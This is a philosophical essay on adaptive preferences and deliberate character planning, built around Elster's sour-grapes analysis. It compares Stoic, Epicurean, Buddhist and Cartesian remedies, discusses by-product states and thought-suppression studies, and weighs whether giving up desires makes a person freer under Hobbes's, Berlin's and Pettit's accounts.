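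Epicurus recommends in *Vatican Sayings* that you judge a desire by asking what will happen to you if you satisfy it and what will happen if you don't. He also tells people to get used to plain food so that they need not fear losing anything better, but he does not tell them to refuse better food. He says that those who need luxury least enjoy it most, and he warns that simple living has a limit too, and that ignoring this limit is as wrong as being extravagant.

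In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus comes close to recommending what the fox did. He says that a desire is unnecessary if it causes no pain when unsatisfied, and that such a desire is easy to get rid of when its object is hard to obtain. So he accepts difficulty as a reason for giving up a desire, but only for desires that one could do without anyway. He attributes unnecessary desires that persist to false opinions, such as the belief that the belly is insatiable.

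Epicurus rejected the practice of imagining losses in advance. Cicero reports in the *Tusculan Disputations* that Epicurus thought it foolish to dwell on evils that may never come, because people who do so are never at ease, and expecting evils does not make them hurt less. Epicurus advised people in trouble to think about past and future pleasures instead. Cicero, who sides with the Stoics on this, replies that nobody can forget a misfortune on command while it "burns" him, and that misfortunes do hurt less when one expects them. He cites the philosopher Anaxagoras, who said when he heard of his son's death that he had known his son was mortal.

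Part of this dispute is about a factual question, whether preparing for a loss makes it hurt less. Suppose that losing her place at the academy would lower a pianist's happiness by 10 units if it took her by surprise and by 6 if she had prepared for it, and that the gloomy evenings spent preparing would lower it by 1. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the place is more than one in four. If Epicurus is right and the loss would lower her happiness by 10 either way, preparing is never worthwhile.

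### The Buddha

In the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, traditionally his first sermon, the Buddha tells five monks that not getting what one wants is suffering, as are sickness, ageing and death. He traces suffering to craving, and says that it ends when craving fades away completely. Getting what one craves does not end craving, because one then craves something else or clings to what one has. Learning to love history, as Owen did, does not end it either, because it gives a person one more thing to lose.

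The Buddha's remedy is the eightfold path, a training that covers speech, conduct and livelihood as well as meditation. He distinguishes it sharply from both self-torment and indulgence. In the *Vitakkasanthana Sutta*, he gives monks five exercises for recurring thoughts of desire, to try in order until one works.

1. Turn to a wholesome thought, as a carpenter drives out a coarse peg with a fine one.
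2. Consider the harm in such thoughts, and feel about them as one would about a carcass hanging round one's neck.
3. Ignore them, like someone who looks away from a thing he does not want to see.
4. Quieten whatever is producing them, as a man who finds he has no reason to hurry slows to a walk, then stands, sits and lies down.
5. Clench the teeth and force them down, as a strong man holds down a weaker one.

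A Stoic relies mainly on argument to convince himself that the thing he wants is not a good, whereas most of these exercises train a monk's attention. Someone who fully agrees with the Buddha's sermon may still keep thinking about dinner, and the exercises give him a way to deal with that.

The wish to be free of desire is itself a desire. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, Uṇṇābha complains to the monk Ānanda that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire, so the path can have no end. Ānanda asks whether Uṇṇābha had wanted to come to the monastery that day, and whether that desire went away when he arrived. Uṇṇābha admits that it did. This is a good answer to the charge that the path is endless, because the wish to be rid of craving can end once the craving has gone. But it leaves open whether the wish helps anyone get rid of craving, and other kinds of character planning face the same problem.

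### Descartes

As a young man, Descartes adopted a similar rule as one of several to live by while he re-examined his opinions. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he resolves to conquer himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires "rather than the order of the world". Once he has done his best to get something and failed, he will regard it as absolutely impossible for him. He reasons that people want only what they think they could somehow obtain. Nobody is upset at not owning the kingdom of Mexico, and he thinks that with enough practice a sick man could regard health in the same way.

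So Descartes changes his belief about what is possible, and expects the desire to disappear by itself. This is close to sour grapes. Marta stopped wanting a career in music because she was convinced that she could not have one, and Descartes tries to produce the same conviction in himself to get the same result. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found that people care less about a freedom when they are certain to lose it, which suggests that his method could work. But a pianist who tells herself that a career is impossible, when it is only unlikely, may not notice when the academy reopens. Descartes requires people to do their best first, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because circumstances change.

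### What a wiser fox would have done

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, in the remark Elster chose as an epigraph, treats the fox as a failed Buddhist who deceived himself about the grapes when he should have seen through his desire. A Buddhist fox would admit that the grapes may be sweet and see that eating them would not have stopped him from wanting things.

The other teachers would have taught the fox to think differently as he left the vine. Their differences are clearest if a bunch of grapes then falls at his feet.

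| Fox | What he changes | What he thinks of the grapes | If a bunch falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fable | His belief about the grapes | They are unripe | He should leave them, if he believes what he said |
| Stoic | His judgement that he needs them to live well | Pleasant, but not a true good | He may eat them, and would not mind if a crow took them |
| Epicurean | A desire he can do without | Delicious, but bread will do | He enjoys them as a treat |
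| Buddhist | Craving itself | Perhaps sweet, but no cure for wanting | He may eat if he is hungry, without clinging to the pleasure |
| Cartesian | His belief that he might reach them | As good as ever | He wants them again |

Kolm's contrast is a little too neat. According to a note to *Sutta 20*, Buddhist commentators advise a monk who desires another living being to meditate on foulness by dwelling on the unpleasant parts of the body. This is very like the fox's disparaging the grapes, although the monk does it knowingly, and Buddhists would say that what he sees is true. The advice also applies more readily to desire for a living being than to desire for fruit.

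These traditions also fit Elster's picture of character planning less well than he suggests. Owen came to value what he could have more highly, as Elster expects of planners. But a Stoic values all external things less, including those he already owns, and a Buddhist tries to weaken his attachment both to things he can have and to things he can't. Only Epicurus, who praised bread and water, clearly encourages people to appreciate what is within reach. This is not a problem for Elster's definition if upgrading the available options is only a typical feature of planning.

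The ancient teachers also would not have agreed to leave some wants unsatisfied. Elster accuses the Buddhists of bad psychology for seeing frustration only as misery. He could have said the same of Epicurus, who held that a happy person doesn't need to look for anything he lacks. A Stoic might claim that he can commit himself fully to a project and enjoy the effort without being frustrated if it fails.

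### Breakey's defence and the worry about a small life

Breakey gives four arguments from happiness for what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, which means dropping a desire that is unlikely to be satisfied and is making one unhappy. All four could apply to a woman who still wants to be a concert pianist years after the closure. She is disappointed whenever she tries and fails. She is anxious because her happiness depends on other people's decisions, and so she misses the tranquillity that Epicurus counted as a pleasure in itself. The desire itself is unpleasant even when nothing happens, like an itch. It also conflicts with her other desires by taking time and money away from them.

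These arguments do not all apply in every case. If she knows there is no hope and has stopped trying, she has nothing to be anxious about and puts nothing into the pursuit, so only the itch remains. If there is some hope, all four apply, but she also has the pleasure of looking forward to what she wants. Disappointment and anxiety also count against any desire that bad luck can thwart, including the desire that one's friends should live. Epictetus accepted that conclusion. Breakey avoids it by limiting his advice to desires that are unlikely to be satisfied.

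One objection is that being unable to get something is poor evidence that it isn't worth having. Breakey answers that what is good for people depends on what they are capable of. Nussbaum, one of his opponents, agrees that children who wished they could fly are better off once they give up the wish. But no human being can fly, whereas many people can play the piano for a living, and only a ministry's decision to close some classes stops these pianists from doing so. Breakey's reply shows that some adaptation brings people closer to what is good for them, but it doesn't show that the pianists' adaptation does.

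He also considers the worry that people who keep dropping desires will end up with mediocre lives, and draws two answers from the Stoics. First, people can keep any ambition within their powers, however much work it takes, and need only stop trying to be more than they can be. Second, they can learn to find happiness in the pursuit rather than the result, and nobody can take that happiness away.

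It is hard to keep one's ambitions within one's powers, because people often discover the limits of their powers only by attempting too much. By Breakey's standard, a girl with a one in fifty chance of a concert career has a desire with little chance of success, but if every such girl gave it up there would be no concert pianists. Finding happiness in the pursuit is a better answer for her, because she can practise as hard as anyone and still have spent her time well if she fails. It would have helped Marta too. If she had loved playing more than the prospect of a career, she would have kept most of what she cared about after the closure, because she could still have played the piano in her parents' front room.

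Breakey argues that such an adapted preference gives a person good reasons for how to live and what to consent to, but doesn't show what other people should have, because it made sense only in her circumstances. So the ministry should take Owen at his word when he turns down a place, though his answer is no reason to keep the classes closed to children who have not yet had to give anything up.

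## States of mind that cannot be brought about by trying

An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake, and falls asleep only once she stops thinking about it. Trying may also hinder some of the changes a character planner wants to make. Owen wanted to stop wishing for a career in music, but trying not to wish for it could keep the wish in mind.

In *States that are Essentially by-products* (1981), Elster described mental and social states that come about only through actions people take for some other purpose. He developed the idea in a chapter of the same name in *Sour Grapes*. His examples include spontaneity, sincerity and dignity. A diarist who wants to become famous for his unrivalled sincerity is writing for an audience, and so isn't being sincere. Elster compares him with a man who wants to be well known as an anonymous donor.

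Most by-products can also be brought about by trying. Someone who cycles to work to save money gets fit as a by-product, but he could also have cycled in order to get fit. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster describes a special case in which an action brings about a certain result only if the person acts for the sake of something else. A scholar who studies the brain because she wants to understand emotion may earn a high reputation, but she is less likely to earn it if reputation is her motive. Elster's other examples include forgetting, believing, laughing, sleeping and "the desire to desire", as when a man wants to overcome impotence.

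Many of these states are useful, so people are tempted to aim at them. Elster calls aiming at them the *moral fallacy* of by-products. A father commits it if he sends his son on a miserable expedition purely to build the boy's character. Elster thinks that behaviour whose only justification is that it builds character will not build it.

The *intellectual fallacy* is to see someone in such a state and conclude that somebody set out to produce it. A guest who admires his hostess's relaxed manner may suppose that she has practised it, but her ease is better evidence that she hasn't. Elster finds something similar in politics, where a government under an irrational system may fail at whatever it attempts, and may never have intended any results it can take credit for.

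### Conceptual and causal obstacles

Mongin reads Elster as describing a logical impossibility, a single desire that contradicts itself. This seems right for spontaneity, because acting spontaneously means acting without calculating the effect, so a remark made in order to be spontaneous isn't spontaneous. Sleep is different, because the concept doesn't rule out falling asleep by trying. Insomniacs fail because the effort keeps them awake, and people with slightly different brains might succeed. Relaxing and being modest are harder to classify.

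Although it is logically impossible to be spontaneous in the very act of trying to be, a person can still plan in January to be spontaneous in June. For example, a shy man could accept every invitation he gets all winter in the hope of becoming easier company. If this works, his jokes in the summer will be as spontaneous as anyone else's.

Other states depend on a person's reasons for acting, so planning ahead doesn't help to bring them about. Elster repeats Montaigne's story of the Spartan Aristodemus, who exposed himself to more danger in a battle than any of his comrades. The Spartans agreed that he had been the bravest but refused him the prize, because he had fought to clear himself of an earlier disgrace. Years of training would not have met this objection, because it concerned his motive.

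### What a planner can and cannot do

Elster came to regret how confident he had been in *Ulysses and the Sirens* about people's ability to shape themselves, and he meant the idea of by-product states as a correction. He called the attempt to produce such states an "excess of will".

Character planning is still possible if "the desire to desire" belongs on the list, because Elster's definition covers only states that people cannot reach either by simply deciding to or through actions whose sole motive is to reach them. Owen wanted to want to teach history, but he couldn't just decide to care about it. He went to lessons, and if he had spent them asking himself whether he cared yet, he would have learned little. At some point he must have become curious about what the teacher was saying. A planner like Owen starts with one motive and has to end up acting on another. He can arrange the circumstances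 for this change but can't choose when it happens.

Losing a desire is in one respect harder than gaining one. Someone who wants to care about history can pay attention to it, but someone who wants to stop caring about music has to keep his attention off it, and he can't check whether he has succeeded without thinking about it. Suppose Owen's longing starts at 8 and halves every week that he leaves it alone, but rises by 2 whenever he checks whether it has gone. If he never checks, it falls to 0.5 in four weeks. If he checks every week, it is still above 4 after each check, however long he continues.

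In this example, not wanting something is a by-product of being busy with other things. The example assumes that thinking about a desire revives it, but that isn't always true. A woman who gave up smoking twenty years ago can ask herself whether she would like a cigarette and find that she wouldn't. The difficulty is therefore causal, and it is probably worst in the early months after quitting, when a former smoker still wants a cigarette.

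### Indirect technologies

Elster raises an objection to his own view. Even if nobody can produce such a state by willing it, there might be indirect ways to produce it, such as a routine, a change of company, hypnosis or a drug. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, uses rewards to illustrate the difference between direct and indirect methods. If someone offers you a reward for raising your arm, you can simply raise it. In other cases, a reward can only get you to do something else that has the desired result.

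Pascal's advice to unbelievers is the most famous method for making oneself believe something. After arguing that it is in their interest to believe in God, he told those who still could not believe to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said. *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief* (1991) defends this advice against three common objections and discusses whether it could help the author's friend Peter, who is having a crisis of doubt.

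A convert who remembers that he believes only because believing was to his advantage has a reason to doubt his belief. He must either forget how he acquired it or come to see the evidence differently. A hypnotist might make him forget, while the company of believers is more likely to change how he sees the evidence, since he will hear their reasons and may find some of them good.

Elster can accept much of this. By 2007 he denied only that people can bring these states about "by a simple decision", and he mentions a child whose solemn order to laugh is so absurd that it makes the other person laugh. In a footnote he adds that a rational person who would refuse to do something directly would also refuse to do it indirectly, but might use indirect means to do something he *could* not do directly. An insomniac would gladly fall asleep at once if she could, so she has no reason of this kind to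 refuse a sleeping pill. Elster thinks most people tempted to steal a library book would feel as guilty about taking a pill to prevent guilt as about stealing the book.

Other ends require a person to give up his reason for pursuing them. *Essential byproducts* (2006) supposes that true happiness requires friends whom one values for their own sake. An egoist cannot have such friends while his own happiness remains his ultimate reason for everything he does. He might join a choir to cheer himself up and come to love the other singers, but by then he would no longer be an egoist.

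The table gives a judgement of how far indirect methods can reach.

| State | Why trying fails | Indirect method | How far it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The effort rouses her | A fixed bedtime or a drug | Completely, since planned sleep is still sleep |
| Belief | Wishing that something were true is no evidence for it | Ritual, company or hypnosis | It can produce belief, but remembering the method may undermine it |
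| Spontaneity | A calculated remark isn't spontaneous | Practice, company or a drink | It works for later remarks, once she has stopped aiming at the effect |
| Wanting something new | Deciding to be interested doesn't make her interested | Lessons and a good teacher | It works if the subject itself begins to hold her attention |
| No longer wanting something | Checking may revive the desire | Absorbing work or new friends | Often, though slowly, and a reminder may bring the desire back |
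| Friendship | The friend has to matter for her own sake | Spending time together | Only if the person's ultimate reasons change |
| Honour for courage | The judges care about the motive | None | Not at all, if they know the motive |

Character planning mostly concerns the fourth and fifth rows, so by-product states slow it down and make it uncertain without ruling it out.

### Trying not to think of something

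Elster calls it a commonplace that nothing fixes an experience in memory like trying to forget it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues tested a similar idea by asking people not to think of a white bear, an example they took from Dostoevsky. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) describes the standard design. Two groups spend several minutes in a laboratory and signal whenever they think of a bear. During one phase, the experimenter asks one group to suppress the thought. In the next, everyone may think about anything.

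People suppressing the thought usually have it less often than the others do, unless the experimenter also gives them a demanding task. Once they are allowed to think freely, they usually think of the bear more often than people who never suppressed it. Wegner explained this with two processes, which *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear* summarises. One searches for other things to think about, while the other monitors for the unwanted thought and must keep it available to recognise it. The monitoring continues after the person stops searching for distractions. Owen's weekly check on his longing would work in much the same way.

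*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), a meta-analysis of controlled studies, found a small to moderate rebound after people tried to suppress a thought. The rebound was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though few studies had included any. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, note that earlier meta-analyses consistently found this later rebound but little sign that suppression backfires while people are doing it. Wegner had expected suppression to backfire immediately mainly when people's minds were busy. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) objects that the extra task used to keep people's minds busy makes them switch between tasks, which could itself disrupt suppression.

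Pressure may be part of why it is hard to suppress a thought. *Taming the white bear* (2023) found that people suppressed a thought more successfully when they felt less pressure to do so, and connects this with reactance. On this view, someone who forbids himself to think about music is in the same position as the boy whose parents banned the film.

Other experiments suggest that suppression can work. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues combined 96 effects from 25 studies that used the Think/No-Think procedure, in which people see a reminder of something they have learned and either recall it or keep it out of mind. Healthy people later remembered less of what they had kept out of mind. So Elster was probably wrong to say that nobody can forget by trying, at least where people practise on one reminder at a time.

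In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), people practised not imagining specific events they feared. Straight after the training, these fears were less vivid, and those that had been more intense at the start tended to fade more (a correlation of 0.28). Three months later, the suppressed fears had faded no more than comparison fears, but they had not rebounded.

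None of this research measured desire. Wegner's experiments measured how often people thought of a white bear, which none of them wanted, and a fear is something people are glad to lose. His results matter for character planning only so far as thinking of something makes the planner want it.

### Wanting to be happy

Moralists have long said that people who aim at happiness miss it. The psychologist Iris Mauss and her colleagues devised a questionnaire about how strongly people value happiness. According to *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* (2021), people who scored high on it were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. In an experiment, Mauss and her colleagues led some participants to value happiness more just before they watched a cheerful film clip, and these participants felt less happy than the others while watching it.

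The experiment is better evidence than the questionnaire, because unhappiness may make people value happiness, as hunger makes people value food. Later results from the questionnaire are mixed. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* (2022), a study of Spanish women, found that those who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but it found no overall link with its other two measures of well-being. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, a survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries, found that those who felt pressure from society to be happy had poorer well-being, particularly in happier countries. It questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether the pressure or the poor well-being came first.

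It is also unclear that these people were *trying* to be happy. Someone who thinks happiness very important may just be more disappointed by a mildly pleasant film. The other half of the 2021 replication is more useful to a planner. Its researchers contrast valuing happiness with "prioritising positivity", which means arranging one's life around activities that tend to bring pleasant feelings, and conclude that the latter is a good way to pursue happiness. A woman who arranges to walk with a friend every Sunday does it partly to feel better, but on the walk she is thinking about her friend.

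### Giving up goals

Research on unattainable goals comes closest to the pianists' situation. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish two tendencies. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* defines *disengagement* as withdrawing effort and commitment from an unattainable goal, and *reengagement* as finding and committing to other goals. Marta and Owen have both disengaged, but only Owen has clearly reengaged.

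Riddell and colleagues reviewed 235 studies for *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025). They found that people who disengage from goals more readily make less progress towards the original goal. Disengaging and reengaging with new goals both go with greater well-being, and each seems to have benefits of its own. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022) describes an earlier meta-analysis in which reengagement was generally more strongly linked to well-being. Disengagement went with fewer negative feelings and a better quality of life, while reengagement went with more positive feelings as well. This fits Elster's remark that people are more satisfied when they think better of what they have than when they think worse of what they lack.

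These are mostly correlations, and people who are already doing well may find it easier to let go. A person can also stop pursuing something and still want it. A pianist who no longer applies anywhere has disengaged, even if she lies awake thinking about auditions. The definition also does not mention how people let go, so the research cannot distinguish those who planned the change from those who adapted without noticing.

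Some evidence suggests that having an alternative makes letting go easier. In an experiment described in the 2022 review, Aspinwall and Richter gave people unsolvable anagrams. Optimistic people with a strong sense of mastery gave up sooner than others when they had another task to turn to.

Deliberate planning seems to help people take up new goals but not let go of old ones. In the two studies reported in *Getting trapped in a dead end?*, people who tended to make if-then plans, such as "if it is Tuesday, I will go to the library", were better at taking up new goals. But in the first study they were worse at letting go of old ones, and in the second so were people with more self-control. The habits that make someone persist with the piano may also make it hard for her to stop wanting it. If so, Owen was sensible to spend his two years working at history and to do little about music except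 stop reading the concert reviews.

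## Whether giving up desires can make a person freer

Once Owen stopped wanting a career as a pianist, nobody was keeping him from anything he wanted. On one old view of freedom, that made him free again, even though the academy's classes were still closed.

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes defined a freeman as someone who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to", a definition Philip Pettit quotes in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009). Hobbes's opponent Bishop Bramhall asked him about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that somebody has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that it is "no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he has a will to play. On this view, if the man decides to stay at home, he stays freely, even though he could not have played.

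Hobbes is right that the shut door does not hinder a man who has no desire to play tennis. If the man had promised a friend a game and stayed at home out of laziness, he could not use the door as an excuse. But suppose he does want to play, finds the door shut, and persuades himself on the walk home that he never cared for tennis. By Hobbes's definition, the door stops hindering him once he loses the desire to play, so he regains his freedom even though the door is still shut.

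### The inner citadel

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, treated this consequence as an objection. He distinguished negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. If negative liberty were the ability to do what one wishes, he wrote, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes, and I am made free." On that definition, a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to want only the life he had designed for them would have liberated them. Berlin thought the tyrant would make them feel free while creating "the very antithesis of political freedom".

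Berlin made a similar complaint about people who deliberately give up their desires, among them Stoics and Buddhist sages. He compares such a person to a king who draws in his frontiers because they are too long to defend. If she no longer cares about her property, or about whether she is in prison, a tyrant has nothing left to threaten her with. Berlin calls this a retreat into an inner citadel. He also compares her to someone with a leg wound that is hard to heal, who ends the pain by cutting off the leg.

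Berlin calls the doctrine behind this retreat a "sublime" but unmistakable form of sour grapes, whereas Elster contrasts the two. The label is unfair as a description of Stoic psychology, since a Stoic can admit that the grapes are sweet. But Berlin is discussing liberty, and the academy is as closed to Owen as it is to Marta. Berlin grants that self-denial can bring integrity and serenity. Someone who escapes an enemy by locking herself in her house may be freer than if he had captured her, but she is hardly freer than if she had defeated him.

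For Berlin, only obstacles that other people create take away political liberty. A pianist who loses the use of her hands to arthritis has lost an ability but no political liberty. The academy case is less clear, because Marta and Owen could have trained elsewhere with enough money. Berlin says people regard poverty as a lack of freedom only if they think other people's arrangements are responsible for it.

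### Pettit's prisoner

The example of a locked cell avoids this complication. Pettit reconstructs Berlin's objection as an argument about choosing between two options, and the argument is easiest to follow if we imagine a prisoner who comes to like his cell.

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice between two options as long as nobody hinders the one he prefers.
2. A prisoner who would rather leave than stay is then unfree, because the jailer would stop him.
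3. If he comes to prefer his cell, nobody hinders what he prefers, so he is now free in that choice.
4. But nobody can become free in a choice just by accommodating himself to an obstacle that someone else has put there.
5. So the supposition is false, and he is free in the choice only if both options are open to him.

The second and third steps only apply the supposition, so the argument depends on the fourth. Hobbes could deny it and say that the contented prisoner is free. But if two prisoners are in neighbouring cells with identical locks, and one loves his cell while the other hates it, only the second is frustrated, though neither is free to leave. If Hobbes called the first prisoner free, he would be using the word to mean "not frustrated", and would need another word for "able to leave".

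The premise is less secure when the obstacle is a threat. Suppose a ruler will confiscate a writer's house if she publishes a pamphlet. If she stops caring about the house, she can publish without hesitation, and it seems natural to say that she is freer to publish than before. But she still cannot both publish and keep the house. The change in her desires has reduced the ruler's power over her, whereas a locked door would block her whatever she desired.

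The premise also doesn't apply to obstacles inside a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver so desperate for cigarettes that she turns towards the tobacconist's, knowing she will probably miss a train she needs to catch. If she lost the craving, she would have more control over where she goes and would be freer in Berlin's positive sense. But she would not be adapting to a barrier someone else had put up, because nobody is stopping her from driving to the station.

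### What the contented prisoner has lost

In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a definition of freedom that doesn't mention desires. On their view, a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent him from doing it. A prisoner who comes to like his cell is still unfree to walk to the market, visit his sister or swim in the river, so his overall freedom is as low as on the day he arrived.

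However, it is hard to compare amounts of freedom without considering desires. A ban on leaving the country and a ban on whistling in lifts both remove a freedom, but most people would say that the first removes more. This is partly because travelling lets people do many other things, but it also seems to be because people care more about travelling. If a measure of freedom takes account of what people care about, adapting their desires can again affect how free they are by that measure.

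Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows how this happens. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical schools, and he comes to prefer farming. To apply one measure, proposed by Puppe and Xu, we combine the options from before and after the ban, find Bob's favourite, and check which of the two sets contains it.

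| What Bob prefers | Is his favourite among the options before the ban (doctor, farmer)? | Is it among the options after the ban (farmer)? | Did the ban reduce his freedom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Being a farmer | Yes | Yes | No |

By this measure, Bob recovers his freedom as soon as he adapts. Costella suggests looking instead at how options let people express themselves, partly by turning some down. An option contributes to this if the person can compare it with her favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not think it worse in every respect she cares about. After adapting to farming, Bob may still think doctors do more good. If so, choosing farming over medicine would have expressed something about him, but the ban prevents him from making that choice.

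This works well as long as Bob's adaptation is incomplete. If he came to think medicine worse in every respect, or became indifferent between the two careers, then by these conditions the loss of medicine would no longer matter to his self-expression. Elster admired this kind of indifference as Stoic self-mastery.

### Two defences of inner freedom

A Stoic can accept all of this about locks and bans and reply that he means a different good. Epictetus claimed only that no master could make a slave act against his own judgement, not that philosophy would get the slave out of his master's house. Being unmoved by threats is valuable, and it resembles the positive liberty of being one's own master. The dispute is then partly about whether to call it freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a political reason not to, namely that the word may hide oppression. People often retreat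 into themselves because society has shut them out, and a ruler who hears them described as free has less reason to let them in.

In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster accepts more of the Stoic view than Berlin did. He thinks it is more justified to call a man free if he consciously shaped himself to want only what he can get than if a ruler or adaptation shaped his wants. He defines a free man as one who is free to do everything he *autonomously* wants to do. Owen meets this definition, and so would a prisoner who had trained himself to like his cell. This need not contradict Pettit's fourth premise, because Elster distinguishes being a free man from being free to do a particular thing, so the trained prisoner could be a free man even though he is not free to leave.

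Elster cannot say which wants are autonomous, so he also uses one of his signs that a want is not adaptive to measure freedom. Other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things she wants to do and is free both to do and *not* to do. A contented prisoner wants to stay in his cell and is free to stay, but he is not free to leave, so staying adds nothing to his freedom. Similarly, going to church adds to a believer's freedom only if she is also free to stay at home.

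Elster allows an exception. Compulsory churchgoing may count towards the believer's freedom after all if she also wants many things that the law forbids, which he takes as another sign that her piety is autonomous. This seems to confuse the autonomy of her desires with her freedom to act. Her longing for banned books may be evidence that her piety is her own, but it doesn't give her any more choice about going to church.

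The measure answers Berlin's objection, because getting rid of a want that one cannot satisfy leaves the total unchanged. When the classes closed, Owen's score fell by one. If he had only stopped wanting to play, it would have stayed at that lower level. It rose again when he began to want to teach history, although it is doubtful whether this made him freer, since the history course had been open to him all along. Marta's score would also rise if she developed a passion for bookkeeping without knowing why, as long as she was free to do something else. Elster's last condition excludes wants for things a person can't avoid, but it doesn't exclude every want caused by the lack of another option.

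The measure has an odder result for the boy who wants to see a film only because his parents have banned it. If they lift the ban, he stops wanting to see the film, so lifting it adds nothing to his freedom as Elster measures it. Hobbes does better here, since he can say that the ban hindered the boy and that lifting it freed him. But if the boy lost interest while the ban was still in force, Hobbes would have to say that this freed him too, although his parents would still stop him from seeing the film.

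### Flattering the doorkeeper

Pettit thinks that Berlin should have taken his objection further. Suppose the prisoner still wants to leave and flatters the jailer into leaving the cell unlocked. Staying and leaving are now both open to him, so on Berlin's view he is free to choose between them. Pettit finds it as absurd to become free by flattering the jailer as by adapting one's desires. He concludes that a person is free in a choice only if nobody has the power to remove one of the options at will. This is the *republican* view of freedom, on which a slave with an indulgent master is still unfree.

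The figures in this table are illustrative. Pettit formalises Hobbes's view by multiplying the chance that a person makes each choice by the chance that someone would interfere with it. The sum over all the choices is the person's risk of being unfree. The prisoner can reduce this risk to zero by getting the door unlocked or by making sure he never tries to open it.

| | He longs to leave | He comes to like his cell | He wins over the jailer |
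|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he tries to leave | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Would the jailer stop him? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would the jailer stop him if he turned hostile? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that someone hinders his choice | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Free on Hobbes's view? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Free on Berlin's view? | No | No | Yes |
| Free on Pettit's view? | No | No | No |

The argument about flattery is weaker than the one about adaptation, because a prisoner who comes to like his cell is still locked in, while one who flatters the jailer into opening the door can walk to the market. Berlin says that people can remove human obstacles by persuasion as well as by force, as when a passenger induces someone to make room for him in a carriage, and that this plainly increases their freedom. Flattery may be an undignified way to persuade someone, but it can still remove the obstacle.

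Flattery may seem a poor way to gain freedom because the prisoner has to keep flattering the jailer. Carter and Kramer can explain this without adopting the republican view, because their definition of freedom takes into account how other people are disposed to act. If the jailer would lock the door again as soon as the flattery stopped, the prisoner is free to leave but not free to leave without flattering him. Goldwater defends a more general reply to Pettit, that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference.

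A jailer who is kind by nature and expects nothing in return is a harder case for Pettit. He would say that the prisoner is still unfree because the jailer could change his mind. But this prisoner has not fawned on anyone, so Pettit can't rely on the absurdity of becoming free by fawning. He needs his separate argument, which starts from Berlin's own ideal that everyone should have an area in which he is his own master. Nobody is master of an area that he occupies by someone else's good will. This argument is a reason to think that freedom requires more than open doors, but someone can reject it and still agree that the prisoner who likes his cell is unfree.

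### Autonomous and unfree

Pettit's fourth premise applies however the prisoner comes to like his cell. He may have stopped minding it without noticing, or he may have trained himself to like it through months of Stoic exercises. In the second case his contentment may be autonomous, but the jailer would stop him at the door either way. A person can also be free to do something without having autonomous desires about it. If the academy reopened and offered Marta a place, she would be free to take it, but her contempt for music would be no more autonomous than before.

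The ministry therefore cannot restore the freedom people lost through the closure by helping them get over it. Suppose it paid for a course that taught former applicants to do what Owen did. Those who succeeded might be happier and no less autonomous, but the course would not give any of them back the choice the ministry took away.

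## Counterexamples to the line between intended and merely caused change

Anyone who took the ministry's course would be planning their character, because they would be trying to change what they want, whereas Marta never tried to. Elster describes this difference in three ways within one paragraph of his chapter in the book edited by Sen and Williams, and Colburn argues that these are three different distinctions.

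### Intention, awareness and higher-order preferences

Elster calls adaptation a causal process and contrasts it with the intentional shaping of desires. He also says that it happens behind a person's back, which suggests that the distinction depends on whether she is aware of it. He adds that something like a drive regulates adaptation, whereas a planner acts on a higher-order preference.

All three descriptions distinguish Marta from Owen, but they give conflicting results for other people. In this table, a "yes" counts towards planning and a "no" towards adaptation.

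| Case | Did she mean to change the desire? | Was she aware of it changing? | Did a higher-order preference change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta comes to find music shallow | No | No | No |
| Owen makes himself care about history | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A wife wants to have only obedient desires, and stops minding the washing-up without noticing | No | No | Yes |
| A woman who is always hungry trains herself to like lentils because they are cheap | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
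| A pianist has a hypnotist remove her longing for music | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pianist notices that she is going off music and lets it happen | No | Yes | No |

### Planning has causes too

Colburn objects to the word "causal" because Owen's change also had causes. The closure made him miserable, and he already had a mild liking for history. Planning is as causal as adaptation unless planners escape physical determinism, a controversial claim that Elster never argues for.

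Elster can reply that he was contrasting "causal" with "intentional", not with "uncaused". For instance, he says that wishful thinking resembles adaptation in being causal rather than intentional. If a man breaks one vase by throwing it and another by tripping over it, both breakages have causes, but he intended only the first. Similarly, Owen's intention to acquire a love of history was one of the causes of that love, while no such intention helped produce Marta's contempt for music.

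The intention also has to produce the change the person had in mind. The soldier went to the front to become braver but became indifferent to suffering, which was not the intended change.

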